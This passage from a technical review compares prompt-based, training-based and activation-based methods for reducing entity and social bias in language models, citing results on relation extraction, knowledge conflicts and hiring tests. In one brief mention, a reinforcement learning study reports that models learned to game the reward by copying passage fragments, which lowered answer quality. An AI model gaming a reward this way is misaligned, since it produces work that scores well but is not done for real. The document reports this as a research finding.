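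The hull method gained 5.7 points on relation extraction from altered texts and lost only 0.3 on ordinary ones. Its reading comprehension result is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues could not reliably find every name in the passages and so applied the hull to training data in which random names had already replaced the answers. The hull should therefore be compared with substitution alone, which it beat by 1.4 points, slightly less than the standard deviation across substitution's three runs (1.5).

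The number of neighbours, $k$, matters because the original name's embedding makes up $1/(k+1)$ of the average. With one neighbour, half of the original embedding remains, and in the invented example the "Microsoft" coordinate would fall only from 10 to 5.5. With too many neighbours, the hull includes names that have little in common with Gates, and the centre loses the "businessperson" signal as well. On altered texts, Wang and colleagues found that intermediate values of $k$ did better than small or large ones. On ordinary texts, performance generally fell as $k$ grew, since what a model has learned about a name is often correct there.

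Stating each entity's type in the input is simpler than the hull method and worked about as well. With types alone, RoBERTa scored 68.9 on altered relation extraction, compared with 68.0 for the hull method without types. Combining them raised the score to 71.8. This supports trying a type label before trying neighbours in a prompt as well.

### Names as distributions

The hull method blurs every name by a fixed recipe. Mensah and colleagues let the model learn how much to blur each one. A small network reads the embedding $x$ of a name and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The model then draws a random embedding from that distribution and mixes it with the original:

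$$z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad x'=(1-\beta)x+\beta z,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The best value of $\beta$ was 0.5, so half of the original embedding always remains. Words that aren't part of a name keep their ordinary embeddings.

Left alone, the network could set $\sigma$ close to zero and pass on everything about the name. Training therefore adds a penalty for every distribution that differs from a standard normal one, which would carry no information about the name. For one coordinate, the penalty is

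$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

With a mean of zero, the penalty is 0 for a variance of 1, 0.10 for a variance of 0.5, and 0.70 for a variance of 0.1. More precise information about a name is penalized more, so the model should keep only what improves its prediction of the relation enough to outweigh the penalty. This idea is known as a *variational information bottleneck*.

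Mensah and colleagues compared their method with the hull method on a general dataset (TACRED), a financial one (REFinD) and a biomedical one (BioRED). They used RoBERTa and LUKE, a related model pretrained on whole entities as well as words. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset and texts | LUKE, none | LUKE, hull | LUKE, variational | RoBERTa, none | RoBERTa, hull | RoBERTa, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
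| TACRED, ordinary | 71.1 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| TACRED, altered | 63.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 | 67.2 |
| REFinD, ordinary | 75.0 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| REFinD, altered | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| BioRED, ordinary | 56.9 | 58.3 | 61.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| BioRED, altered | 51.8 | 53.4 | 58.7 | 47.9 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

With LUKE, the variational method beat the hull in all six comparisons, most clearly on altered biomedical texts. With RoBERTa, the two roughly tied, except on ordinary biomedical texts, where the variational method led by 5.7 points. The table also confirms the hull's result with RoBERTa on TACRED. Random substitution held up less well, scoring 61.2 on the altered texts in this rerun, no better than the model without any intervention. However, Mensah and colleagues made their own altered texts, so the two tests were not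 identical.

Mensah and colleagues also interpret low variance as a sign that the model relies on the name, and high variance as a sign that it relies on the rest of the sentence. In their illustration, Microsoft has a narrow distribution and OpenAI a wide one because the model knows less about OpenAI. By that reasoning, names absent from the training data should have a higher variance, but on REFinD the share of examples with a variance above 0.2 fell from 9.7% to 4.0% with LUKE and from 42.5% to 28.7% with RoBERTa. They conclude that the model relied more on the unfamiliar names. A swap test comparing names of low and high variance would check this more directly.

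### Fine-tuning generative models

The hull and variational experiments used small models that choose a relation from a list or mark the answer in a passage. Mensah and colleagues concede that their work doesn't easily extend to large language models. Developers who want a generative model to follow the text it is given have mostly returned to substitution, training the model on passages with false answers.

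In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 such examples from two collections of questions. Their program swaps answers much as Longpre and colleagues' did, drawing replacements from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers. In a passage about Lourdes, for example, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous. The program succeeded with 56.7% of the questions, and most failures were answers it couldn't match to a name.

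Some of the results make little sense. After "Amritsar" replaced "Chicago", one passage had the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentioned the "Amritsar White Sox". In another example, the new answer is Sri Lanka, but the passage as printed still gives the Maldives. An automatic audit of 200 examples found no errors because it made only mechanical checks, such as whether the new name was present and the old one gone. A model trained on such data could learn either to follow the text or to pick whichever name looks out of place.

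Fine-tuning can certainly change a learned habit. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, show this for *extrapolation bias*, the tendency to expect recent trends to continue. This is not entity bias, and their prompts contain only numbers, but the method would work with any set of corrected answers. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them:

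$$W'=W_0+BA.$$

The update $BA$ has a low rank, like the one Dherin and colleagues derived for examples in a prompt, but it is permanent and the same for every word. Training Qwen3-32B this way cost a few hundred dollars.

In one experiment, the model saw 40 values of an artificial series and forecast the next two. Gao and colleagues measured its overreaction by checking whether the forecasts it revised upward tended to be too high. They then trained it on about 30,000 examples with the mathematically best forecast as the answer. Before training, the overreaction coefficient, which is zero for a forecaster who doesn't overreact, ranged from −0.456 to −0.260 across six kinds of series. After training, it ranged from −0.073 to −0.003 and didn't differ significantly from zero for any of them. Two instructions in the prompt had left the coefficient significantly different from zero for every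 kind of series.

The descriptive statistics show that the correction was incomplete. The best forecast for a series of pure noise around zero is always zero, yet the trained model's forecasts two steps ahead averaged 6.0, compared with 3.0 before training. In a second experiment, with real share returns, training changed the weight on the latest month's return from 0.394 to −0.120, so the model's forecasts no longer extrapolated recent gains. But its average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%. A developer who measured only the extrapolation bias would have missed this rise. Corrections for social bias can overshoot too. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on anti-stereotypical sentences reduced how often Mistral-7B preferred the stereotype from 65.2% to 47.6%, below the 50%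 that would indicate no preference.

### Preference training

*Preference training* shows the model a good answer and a bad one and teaches it to prefer the good one, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shows it only the good one. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used preference training to make models follow passages that contradict what they learned in training.

Bi and colleagues built their examples from a public database of facts. One question asks for the head of state of the footballer Bobby Moore's country of citizenship. In the altered passage, Moore is American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The reasoning in the preferred answer follows the passage to Komšić, while that in the rejected answer follows the real facts to Charles III. Their benchmark, ConFiQA, contains 18,000 questions, divided equally between those that need one fact, those that need several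 facts of which one is false, and those where every fact is false.

The training method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It compares how likely the model in training is to give each answer with how likely it was before training. If $r_w$ is the ratio of these two probabilities for the faithful answer and $r_l$ the ratio for the remembered one, the loss for one example is

$$\ln\!\left(1+\left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

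where $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the faithful answer and halves that of the remembered one, the loss with $\beta=1$ falls to 0.22. It would fall just as far if the faithful answer stayed where it was and the remembered one became four times less likely. So the method can work by suppressing what the model remembers as well as by promoting what the text supports.

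The table shows results on the questions that need one fact. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that followed the passage, then the memorization ratio.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on faithful answers | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 / 29.4 | 63.2 / 28.5 | 92.3 / 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 / 55.3 | 36.9 / 53.3 | 69.7 / 15.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 / 50.8 | 39.4 / 50.4 | 78.6 / 12.3 |
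| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 / 65.4 | 24.8 / 63.3 | 74.3 / 13.5 |

The gains carried over to altered passages from Natural Questions. After training, the four models gave the passage's answer 89% to 98% of the time. Questions in which every fact was false remained difficult, and the models followed the passage on only about half of them.

Bi and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can't teach faithfulness effectively. But fine-tuning changed the models so little in their experiments that the training may have been too light. *SFAD* (2026) supports their view. On 200 held-out conflicts, a fine-tuned model still relied heavily on memory, and preference training reduced that reliance. A later comparison on Llama-3-8B is more favorable to fine-tuning.

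They also checked for damage with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the models' accuracy at picking the single best answer changed by about two points at most. But every training example rewarded the model for accepting a false document as true, and TruthfulQA includes no documents, so it can't measure whether the models became more likely to do this.

### Reinforcement learning with true and false passages

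Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on more varied data in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*. GPT-4o wrote passages for 10,000 questions of four kinds. The passages state the answer plainly, require several steps of reasoning, mix in unrelated passages, or contain false facts.

They used reinforcement learning instead of pairs of answers. The model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them by fixed rules, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. Each response contains some reasoning, a full answer in sentences and a short answer of a few words. The program gives one point for a correct short answer, one for the right format, and one if the model can still answer the question when the full answer replaces the passage. Without this last check, the models learned to copy fragments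 of the passage, and the average quality of their longer texts fell from 79.7 to 23.5 out of 100.

Si and colleagues compared the result with the alternatives on Llama-3-8B. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | Context-DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False passages (ConFiQA) | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| True versions of ConFiQA | 59.3 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 84.9 |
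| False passages, multiple choice | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| Retrieved passages, some without the answer | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |

On ConFiQA, plain fine-tuning nearly matched Context-DPO, but accuracy on retrieved passages fell by more than half. The fine-tuning may have trained the model not to use its memory, which it needs when a passage doesn't contain the answer.

Before training, Llama-3 did almost as badly on true passages as on false ones. Memory should have caused far fewer mistakes on the true passages, so many of the mistakes must have had other causes, such as losing track of the steps in a question. An ablation supports this. Training raised Llama-3's average accuracy on the short-answer tests from 51.9% to 73.1%. When Si and colleagues replaced the false training passages with true ones, accuracy still reached 67.8%, so the false passages accounted for about a quarter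 of the gain. Their share was probably larger on tests where the text contradicted the model's memory, since the average also includes tests without such conflicts.

After Context-DPO training, Llama-3 was 13 points more accurate on false passages than on true ones. One possible reason is that every rejected answer in the training was a true fact, so the model could lower its loss by avoiding whatever it remembered. This would reduce accuracy on true passages, where the remembered answer is the correct one. But plain fine-tuning, which has no rejected answers, produced a similar gap, so this can't be the whole explanation.

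Measurements of the original problem also differ between studies. Before training, Llama-3-8B followed the passage on 35.8% of ConFiQA's one-fact questions in Bi and colleagues' test and on 69.7% in Si and colleagues'. The second figure equals the score Bi and colleagues report after Context-DPO. Bi and colleagues scored more strictly, rejecting responses that also mentioned the original answer, and the prompts may have differed too. A percentage improvement over a model's starting score therefore means little unless the prompt and the scoring are the same.

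### Training the model's attention

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) retrained models with several of these methods on the same part of ConFiQA. Context-DPO raised exact match on one-fact questions from 49.0% to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.0% to 52.7% for Mistral-7B, but barely changed it for Qwen3-8B (64.2% before, 63.9% after). Qwen3-8B reached 86.5% with Si and colleagues' method, so it could learn the task, and the Context-DPO settings probably didn't suit it.

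The paper's own method, ProbeRAG, first has GPT-4o split a passage into single statements and keeps those most similar to the question. A small classifier, called a *probe*, then reads the model's internal state for each statement and predicts whether it contradicts what the model remembers. The program marks the conflicting statements, and fine-tuning teaches the model to pay attention to them. Attention weights determine how much each word draws on each earlier word. With $\alpha_{ij}$ for the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ of a conflicting statement, the training adds the average of $1-\alpha_{ij}$ over all such pairs to the ordinary loss:

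$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}(1-\alpha_{ij}).$$

Performance was best with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3 and fell above 0.3. A word's attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to the conflicting statements leaves less for the question and the rest of the passage.

ProbeRAG scored between 91.7% and 94.3% on the one-fact questions with all three models. Removing either the attention training or the probe lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 91.7% to 86.4%. The method is more complicated to run than the others because every new passage has to be split and run through the probe. Llama-3-8B could do the splitting in place of GPT-4o, but the score dropped by about two points.

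All of these methods need training data. *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) reduces the effort of collecting it by having the model generate its own faithful and unfaithful answers. With Llama-3-8B, this improved recall of the passage's content by 6.2% over the best competing method.

A probe could also help with the problem that training on false passages creates. ProbeRAG's probe detected conflicts in ConFiQA about 87% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B. ProbeRAG uses the probe only to make the model follow the passage, but a developer could instead have it alert a person, who would decide whether the document or the model's memory was out of date.

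## Prompt changes compared with changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues published a prompt method and a training method in the same paper, but we can't tell from their results which works better. They ran the placeholder prompt on text-davinci-003, a general-purpose model, and the convex hull method on RoBERTa and SpanBERT, two much smaller models that they trained for one task each. The datasets and measures also differed, and so did the baselines. The placeholder prompt beat the best competing prompt by 20.5 points, while the convex hull method beat the same model with no intervention by 5.7 points.

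Nobody outside OpenAI could have applied the hull method to text-davinci-003. A fair comparison has to use open-weight models, where anyone can apply both the hull method and a placeholder prompt. Several such comparisons now exist, but nearly all deal with social bias, and most test instructions rather than placeholders.

### Anti-bias instructions in a hiring test

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models more than a hundred real résumés of IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. In a swap test, they changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and measured the difference in interview rates.

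Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions: a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stern warning against favouring or disfavouring any group, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about fair hiring. In the simple version of the test, the prompt said little else about the job. In the realistic version, it also named the employer and the job's location, and quoted the company's careers page on its culture. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose Black candidates than white ones, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the results with an added edit to the model's activations, which requires open weights.

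| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's company details | With details and activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 6.6 | not possible |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.2 | 8.9 | not possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not possible |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions seemed to work until the prompt looked like one a company might actually use. The models then favoured Black candidates over White candidates and, usually by less, women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected the passages about diversity in the text from Meta, but deleting them left the gaps about as large, and texts from General Motors and Palantir had similar effects. They have no explanation for why company details matter so much.

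No instruction was best for every model. With Mistral, the stern warning left a gap of 4.1 points, while the other three instructions left gaps of 13.0 to 14.9. The same warning left Gemini with a gap of 10.8 points, twice the gap left by the request to check assumptions. With GPT-4o, that request left a gap of 9.6 points and the short legal reminder left 1.3. A user would have to test each instruction on the chosen model, with the full prompt.

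Newer models may be less biased, but the evidence doesn't settle this. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. Every later model either favoured Black candidates, by at most 3.0 points, or showed no significant racial gap. GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap for race or gender. But these prompts contained only the employer's name and a few facts about the job. Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps with short prompts, so larger gaps could still appear when a company adds its own text.

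Instructions can also change a model's decisions in ways unrelated to bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a request to explain the reasoning and a statement encouraging diversity, and neither consistently reduced gender bias. The request for reasoning reduced the models' overall willingness to hire by 15% when names indicated gender and by 26% when pronouns did.

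### College names and written reasoning

Hiding a candidate's name doesn't prevent racial bias if the rest of the résumé reveals the candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's company details in the prompt, Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. The other two open-weight models favoured them by about 2.5 points.

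A candidate's college may signal things other than race, such as prestige. However, Karvonen and Marks built an activation edit from a separate set of texts to neutralise race and gender, and it also shrank the gaps associated with college, so race was probably a large part of the cause. A user could also replace the college with a placeholder, but would then lose legitimate information about the candidate's education.

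Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer seemed to help at first. When the prompt included details about Meta, the racial gap was 0.1 percentage points for Gemini, 3.9 for GPT-4o and 2.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test. But when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%, the gaps grew to 7.4, 4.6 and 7.8 points respectively. GPT-4o's gap was the smallest in points but large relative to its acceptance rate, which had fallen to about 20%. Under one of the instructions, it accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white ones.

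A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o both found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's built-in reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the name and pronouns changed its decision. Its stated reason for accepting one résumé under the name Tamika Williams was that the candidate's government IT skills were "transferable". It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly on the grounds that the experience was mostly governmental and military. Someone reading either explanation alone would find nothing wrong with it. These results also cast doubt on front-door methods such as *Causal Prompting*, which assume that the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

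### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks's alternative is to find the direction in a model's activations that distinguishes two groups and move every activation to the midpoint between them. They do this in each layer, separately for race and gender:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from both groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
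2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
3. Find where each average lies along $u$ and take the midpoint, $b=\tfrac12(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u)$.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation $v$ to the midpoint along each direction:

$$v'=v-\sum_{d}(v\cdot u_d-b_d)\,u_d,$$

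where $d$ runs over race and gender.

For an invented example with one direction and two coordinates, let $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and suppose the two groups average 4 and 2 along $u$, so $b=3$. The activation $(5,\,2.5)$ has a component of $0.6\times5+0.8\times2.5=5$ along $u$. The edit subtracts $2u$ and leaves $(3.8,\,0.9)$, whose component along $u$ is 3. The edit doesn't change the component perpendicular to $u$.

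The convex hull method also replaces a distinctive value with a central one, but only for names in the input layer, and it requires training. The activation edit works at *inference*, while the model is in use, at every word and in every layer. It doesn't change the weights, and the user can switch it off for the next call. It intervenes on a causal mediator, the model's internal representation of race or gender. Li, Tang and colleagues pointed out that a prompt can't set this mediator to a chosen value.

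Karvonen and Marks report that the edit kept the average gap below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%. With General Motors' details and the instruction to be highly selective, it reduced racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.8 points to less than 1 point each. These averages slightly understate the remaining bias, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B's four racial gaps after the edit ranged from 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates to 2.7 in favour of white ones, and one of its gender gaps was still 5.4 points. But the edit still worked much better than any of the instructions did with Mistral or Gemma-3 12B.

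The edit reduced general ability only slightly in most models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In early trials, moving activations to zero instead of the midpoint damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

A less obvious drawback is that the edit can change how strict a model is. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but this increase is too large for that explanation. Under the legal reminder, the model chose 43% of white and 56% of Black candidates before the edit, and 72% and 73% after it. Removing a preference should bring the two rates together near their old values, not far above both. A swap test would not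 detect the overall rise because it only compares the groups with each other.

### What the hiring test leaves open

Karvonen and Marks compared the internal edit with prompt instructions but not with placeholders. Replacing the name and pronouns with placeholders would have made the two résumés identical and so closed the gap automatically, as in Wang and Song's test. The college experiment shows what replacing only the name would miss, but not how well a more thorough replacement would work.

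The edit also suits social bias better than entity bias. For both race and gender, Karvonen and Marks had two groups to compare and plenty of example texts. An entity bias, such as Gates's association with founding Microsoft, involves a single fact, and a user would need a separate direction for each one. Minder and colleagues found a direction that controls whether a model follows the text or its memory. This direction looks more promising for entity bias because it doesn't depend on the entity.

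*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a related bias, in which a model's judgment of whether an argument is logically valid is influenced by whether the conclusion agrees with what the model learned in training. The score rises with accuracy and falls with the influence of this bias. With Qwen-2.5-7B in English, changing the activations gave a score of 95.0, and fine-tuning gave 98.6. But strong changes to the activations sharply reduced performance on tests of factual knowledge. A method that makes a model disregard what it learned in training may do so even when the user needs that knowledge.

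### When prompting wins

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares four prompt methods with four training methods on the same models. One test used BBQ's ambiguous questions, like the one about the two receptionists, and the other used five-turn conversations that invite biased replies. The table gives the percentage of responses that counted as free of bias, averaged over six open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

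| Method | BBQ | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 72.2 |
| Prompt: warn about the type of bias | 63.9 | 92.0 |
| Prompt: answer, then remove bias and answer again | 79.0 | 89.7 |
| Prompt: have the model rewrite the question first | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Prompt: reason step by step to avoid bias | 85.5 | 96.2 |
| Fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical answers | 51.4 | 74.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 58.0 | 77.4 |
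| Subtracting a "bias vector" from the weights | 71.3 | 73.7 |

To get the bias vector, Xu and colleagues trained a copy of the model to give biased answers and recorded how its weights changed. They then changed the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction. They tested the remaining training method, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards both helpful and harmless answers, on only four of the models, and it usually made them worse. GPT-4o mini, which they could only prompt, improved from 46.9% to 92.5% on BBQ with step-by-step reasoning.

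Prompting clearly scored best on the BBQ test, but the test favours it. Each question includes an instruction to choose one of two people, with no other option, so random guessing would score about 50%, close to the models' scores before debiasing. A response counts as free of bias if it declines to choose or names the person who doesn't fit the stereotype. A model that always named that person would therefore score 100%. Most of the gain from prompting probably comes from models declining to choose instead of guessing. Fine-tuning and preference training couldn't teach this directly, because their examples always rewarded an anti-stereotypical statement and never an admission that the text doesn't give the answer.

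Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts work better than changes inside the model because models give the prompt priority over stored information. That fits the evidence on knowledge conflicts in newer models, but they didn't test it. They also didn't combine the two approaches, although a user could send a careful prompt to a fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning and preference training had small side effects, changing accuracy on two tests of comprehension and everyday reasoning by at most two percentage points. Subtracting the bias vector lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the reasoning test from 94% to 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues didn't run these tests on the prompt methods, but one of those methods, having the model rewrite the question, sometimes changed the question's meaning.

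### Spillover to other biases

Reducing one bias can increase another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted race, gender, religion and profession one at a time, and measured all four biases each time. They used StereoSet, a test on which an unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped continuation of a text exactly half the time.

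| Method | What it changes | Runs in which the targeted stereotype became less likely |
|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | Some of the weights | 72.5% |
| Anti-bias instruction with examples | The prompt | 45.0% |
| Removing a bias direction from the last five layers | Activations | 42.5% |
| Removing it from the second-to-last layer only | Activations | 35.0% |

A method with small random effects would make the stereotype less likely about half the time, and only BiasEdit clearly did better than that. Even its figure is hard to interpret, because a model that already preferred the stereotype less than half the time would count as a success if that rate fell further below 50%.

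Chand and colleagues also used StereoSet's combined score. If $L$ is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible continuation to a meaningless one, and $S$ the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype, the score is

$$L\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}.$$

This score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of runs, and it worsened significantly for the other three biases in 31.5% of the checks. Attempts to reduce racial bias, for instance, lowered the score for professions by 3.2 points on average. Chand and colleagues think this happens because models learn overlapping representations of race, religion, gender and work, so changing one disturbs the others.

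These results may not contradict the success of Karvonen and Marks's edit, because the methods differ. Chand and colleagues removed the direction entirely, the version of the edit that damaged Gemma-3, and they found the direction from a few phrase pairs such as "He is" and "She is". Their models were also smaller. The prompt method was at a disadvantage too, because seven of the ten models had not been tuned to follow instructions. The results still show the need to test for spillover. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together and didn't report the effect on age, religion or disability.

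### Prompting against a model's built-in preferences

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied how much of a model's built-in bias remains under different prompts. They used the pronoun questions from WinoBias. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female, then averaged the absolute differences.

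With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3-8B's average difference was 27.8 points. The best anti-bias instruction reduced it only to 25.8, and asking the model to correct its own answer increased it to 29.6. The method of Li, Tang and colleagues, which first asks a neutral version of the question, reduced it to 5.7, but accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.3%. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to testing a placeholder.

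Sivakumar and colleagues are less optimistic about debiasing through the prompt, because the pattern of bias across occupations often persisted. They compared each occupation's bias under a prompt with the bias in the model's own probabilities, measured before they asked it any multiple-choice questions. With the neutral question, the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.69 for Llama-3-8B, but it was still 0.88 for Llama-3-70B, 0.93 for Falcon-40B and 0.95 for Mistral-7B. However, the correlation can be high even when a prompt greatly reduces the bias. If a prompt cut every occupation's bias to a tenth of its size, the correlation would be 1.

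Instruction tuning didn't eliminate the pattern either. It reduced the average difference in Mistral-7B's probabilities from 40.9 to 34.1 points, and in Falcon-40B's from 30.9 to 29.5. The correlation between the versions before and after tuning was 0.99 for Mistral-7B and 0.98 for Falcon-40B. In a preliminary experiment, changing the activations of the few attention components that responded most strongly to the bias only partly reduced that bias.

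### Fine-tuning through a vendor

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* compares prompting GPT-4o with fine-tuning it through OpenAI. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder gave the model a premise and a yes-or-no question about cause and effect, then fine-tuned it on 160 examples with written reasoning. They also tested GPT-5, which customers couldn't fine-tune.

| Premise | Example | Prompting | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
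|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with what the model knows | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% | about 90% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | about 50% | slightly higher |

Guessing would score 50%, so fine-tuning taught GPT-4o to use new premises but hardly helped with premises that contradicted what it had learned in training, the case in which entity bias causes errors. When the premise was irrelevant, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's.

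To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts. When fine-tuned on counterfactual questions, these models first learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, and they never learned to ignore irrelevant premises reliably. The models learned to handle all cases almost perfectly when the original training included the same kind of questions, but someone who can only fine-tune a finished model can't change that training.

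The experiment may underestimate fine-tuning because it used only 160 examples, compared with the 10,000 questions that Si and colleagues used. The task is also harder than reading an answer from a passage, because the model has to accept one false claim while still using the rest of its knowledge. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so its customers will soon not have this option anyway.

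### Steering the output probabilities

A large model's answers can also change without any change to its weights or activations if the user adjusts the probability of each word before the model commits to it. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small models for this. They fine-tune one on the information the large model should forget and the other on information it should keep. If $P$ is the large model's probability for the next word, $p$ the "forget" model's and $q$ the "keep" model's, the adjusted probability is proportional to

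$$P\times\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model gives "founder" 0.8 and "visitor" 0.2, the "forget" model 0.9 and 0.1, and the "keep" model 0.5 each. With $\alpha=1$, the products are $0.8\times0.5/0.9=0.44$ and $0.2\times0.5/0.1=1$. Scaled to add up to 1, they give "founder" 0.31 and "visitor" 0.69.

Merchant and Levy tried this on Gemma-3 27B with two 4-billion-parameter models. It significantly reduced Gemma's recall of company mergers with almost no loss on MMLU. It also changed Gemma's choice of airline shares when the "forget" model was trained on reports from 2014 to 2016 and the "keep" model on reports from 2022 to 2024. Gemma's original choices resembled entity bias because they relied on the airlines' outdated reputations.

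The two small models add about 30% to the computation per word. In a separate test on news articles, Merchant and Levy replaced them with simple tables of three-word sequences, which needed almost no computation and still worked well. The main weakness is mismatched formatting. If the large model is about to write a company's name where a small one would write a ticker symbol, the difference between the small models' predictions is mostly noise.

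*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) runs the same model twice, once with the news and once with a prompt designed to bring out what the model has memorized about the company. It then subtracts part of the second answer from the first, by an amount that depends on the company and the date. The method needs no small models. It resembles the subtraction in CoRE, but works on a generative model without retraining it.

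Both methods require a score for every possible next word, and the user has to choose each word before the model continues. An interface that returns only finished text doesn't allow this. Merchant and Levy ran all their finance tests on models with open weights. The method in Raheem (2026), *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, requires less access. A second model judges candidate words for fairness and fluency, and Raheem applied this to GPT-4o mini as well as to three open-weight models. With a filter that calls the judge only for words that might be biased, generation took about twice the usual computation for the better-behaved models.

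### Choosing by access, cost and side effects

Repeated rewriting makes each prompt longer, so the extra computation adds up over a long conversation. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to change a few neurons instead. Training requires more computation at the start, and saves computation overall only if the user makes enough calls and keeps the same model.

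Prompt changes are easier to check than changes inside the model in one respect, because anyone can read what changed. But *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) finds internal signals that influence hiring decisions and differ between demographic groups, even where those decisions don't directly show a difference. Only someone with access to the weights can look for such signals. Changing the model itself also requires more checking, because the change may affect unrelated tasks.

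| Method | Access needed | Cost per call | How long it lasts | Known side effects | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-bias instruction | Text only | A few more words | One call | Can make decisions stricter; may fail when the prompt changes | Swap test with the full prompt |
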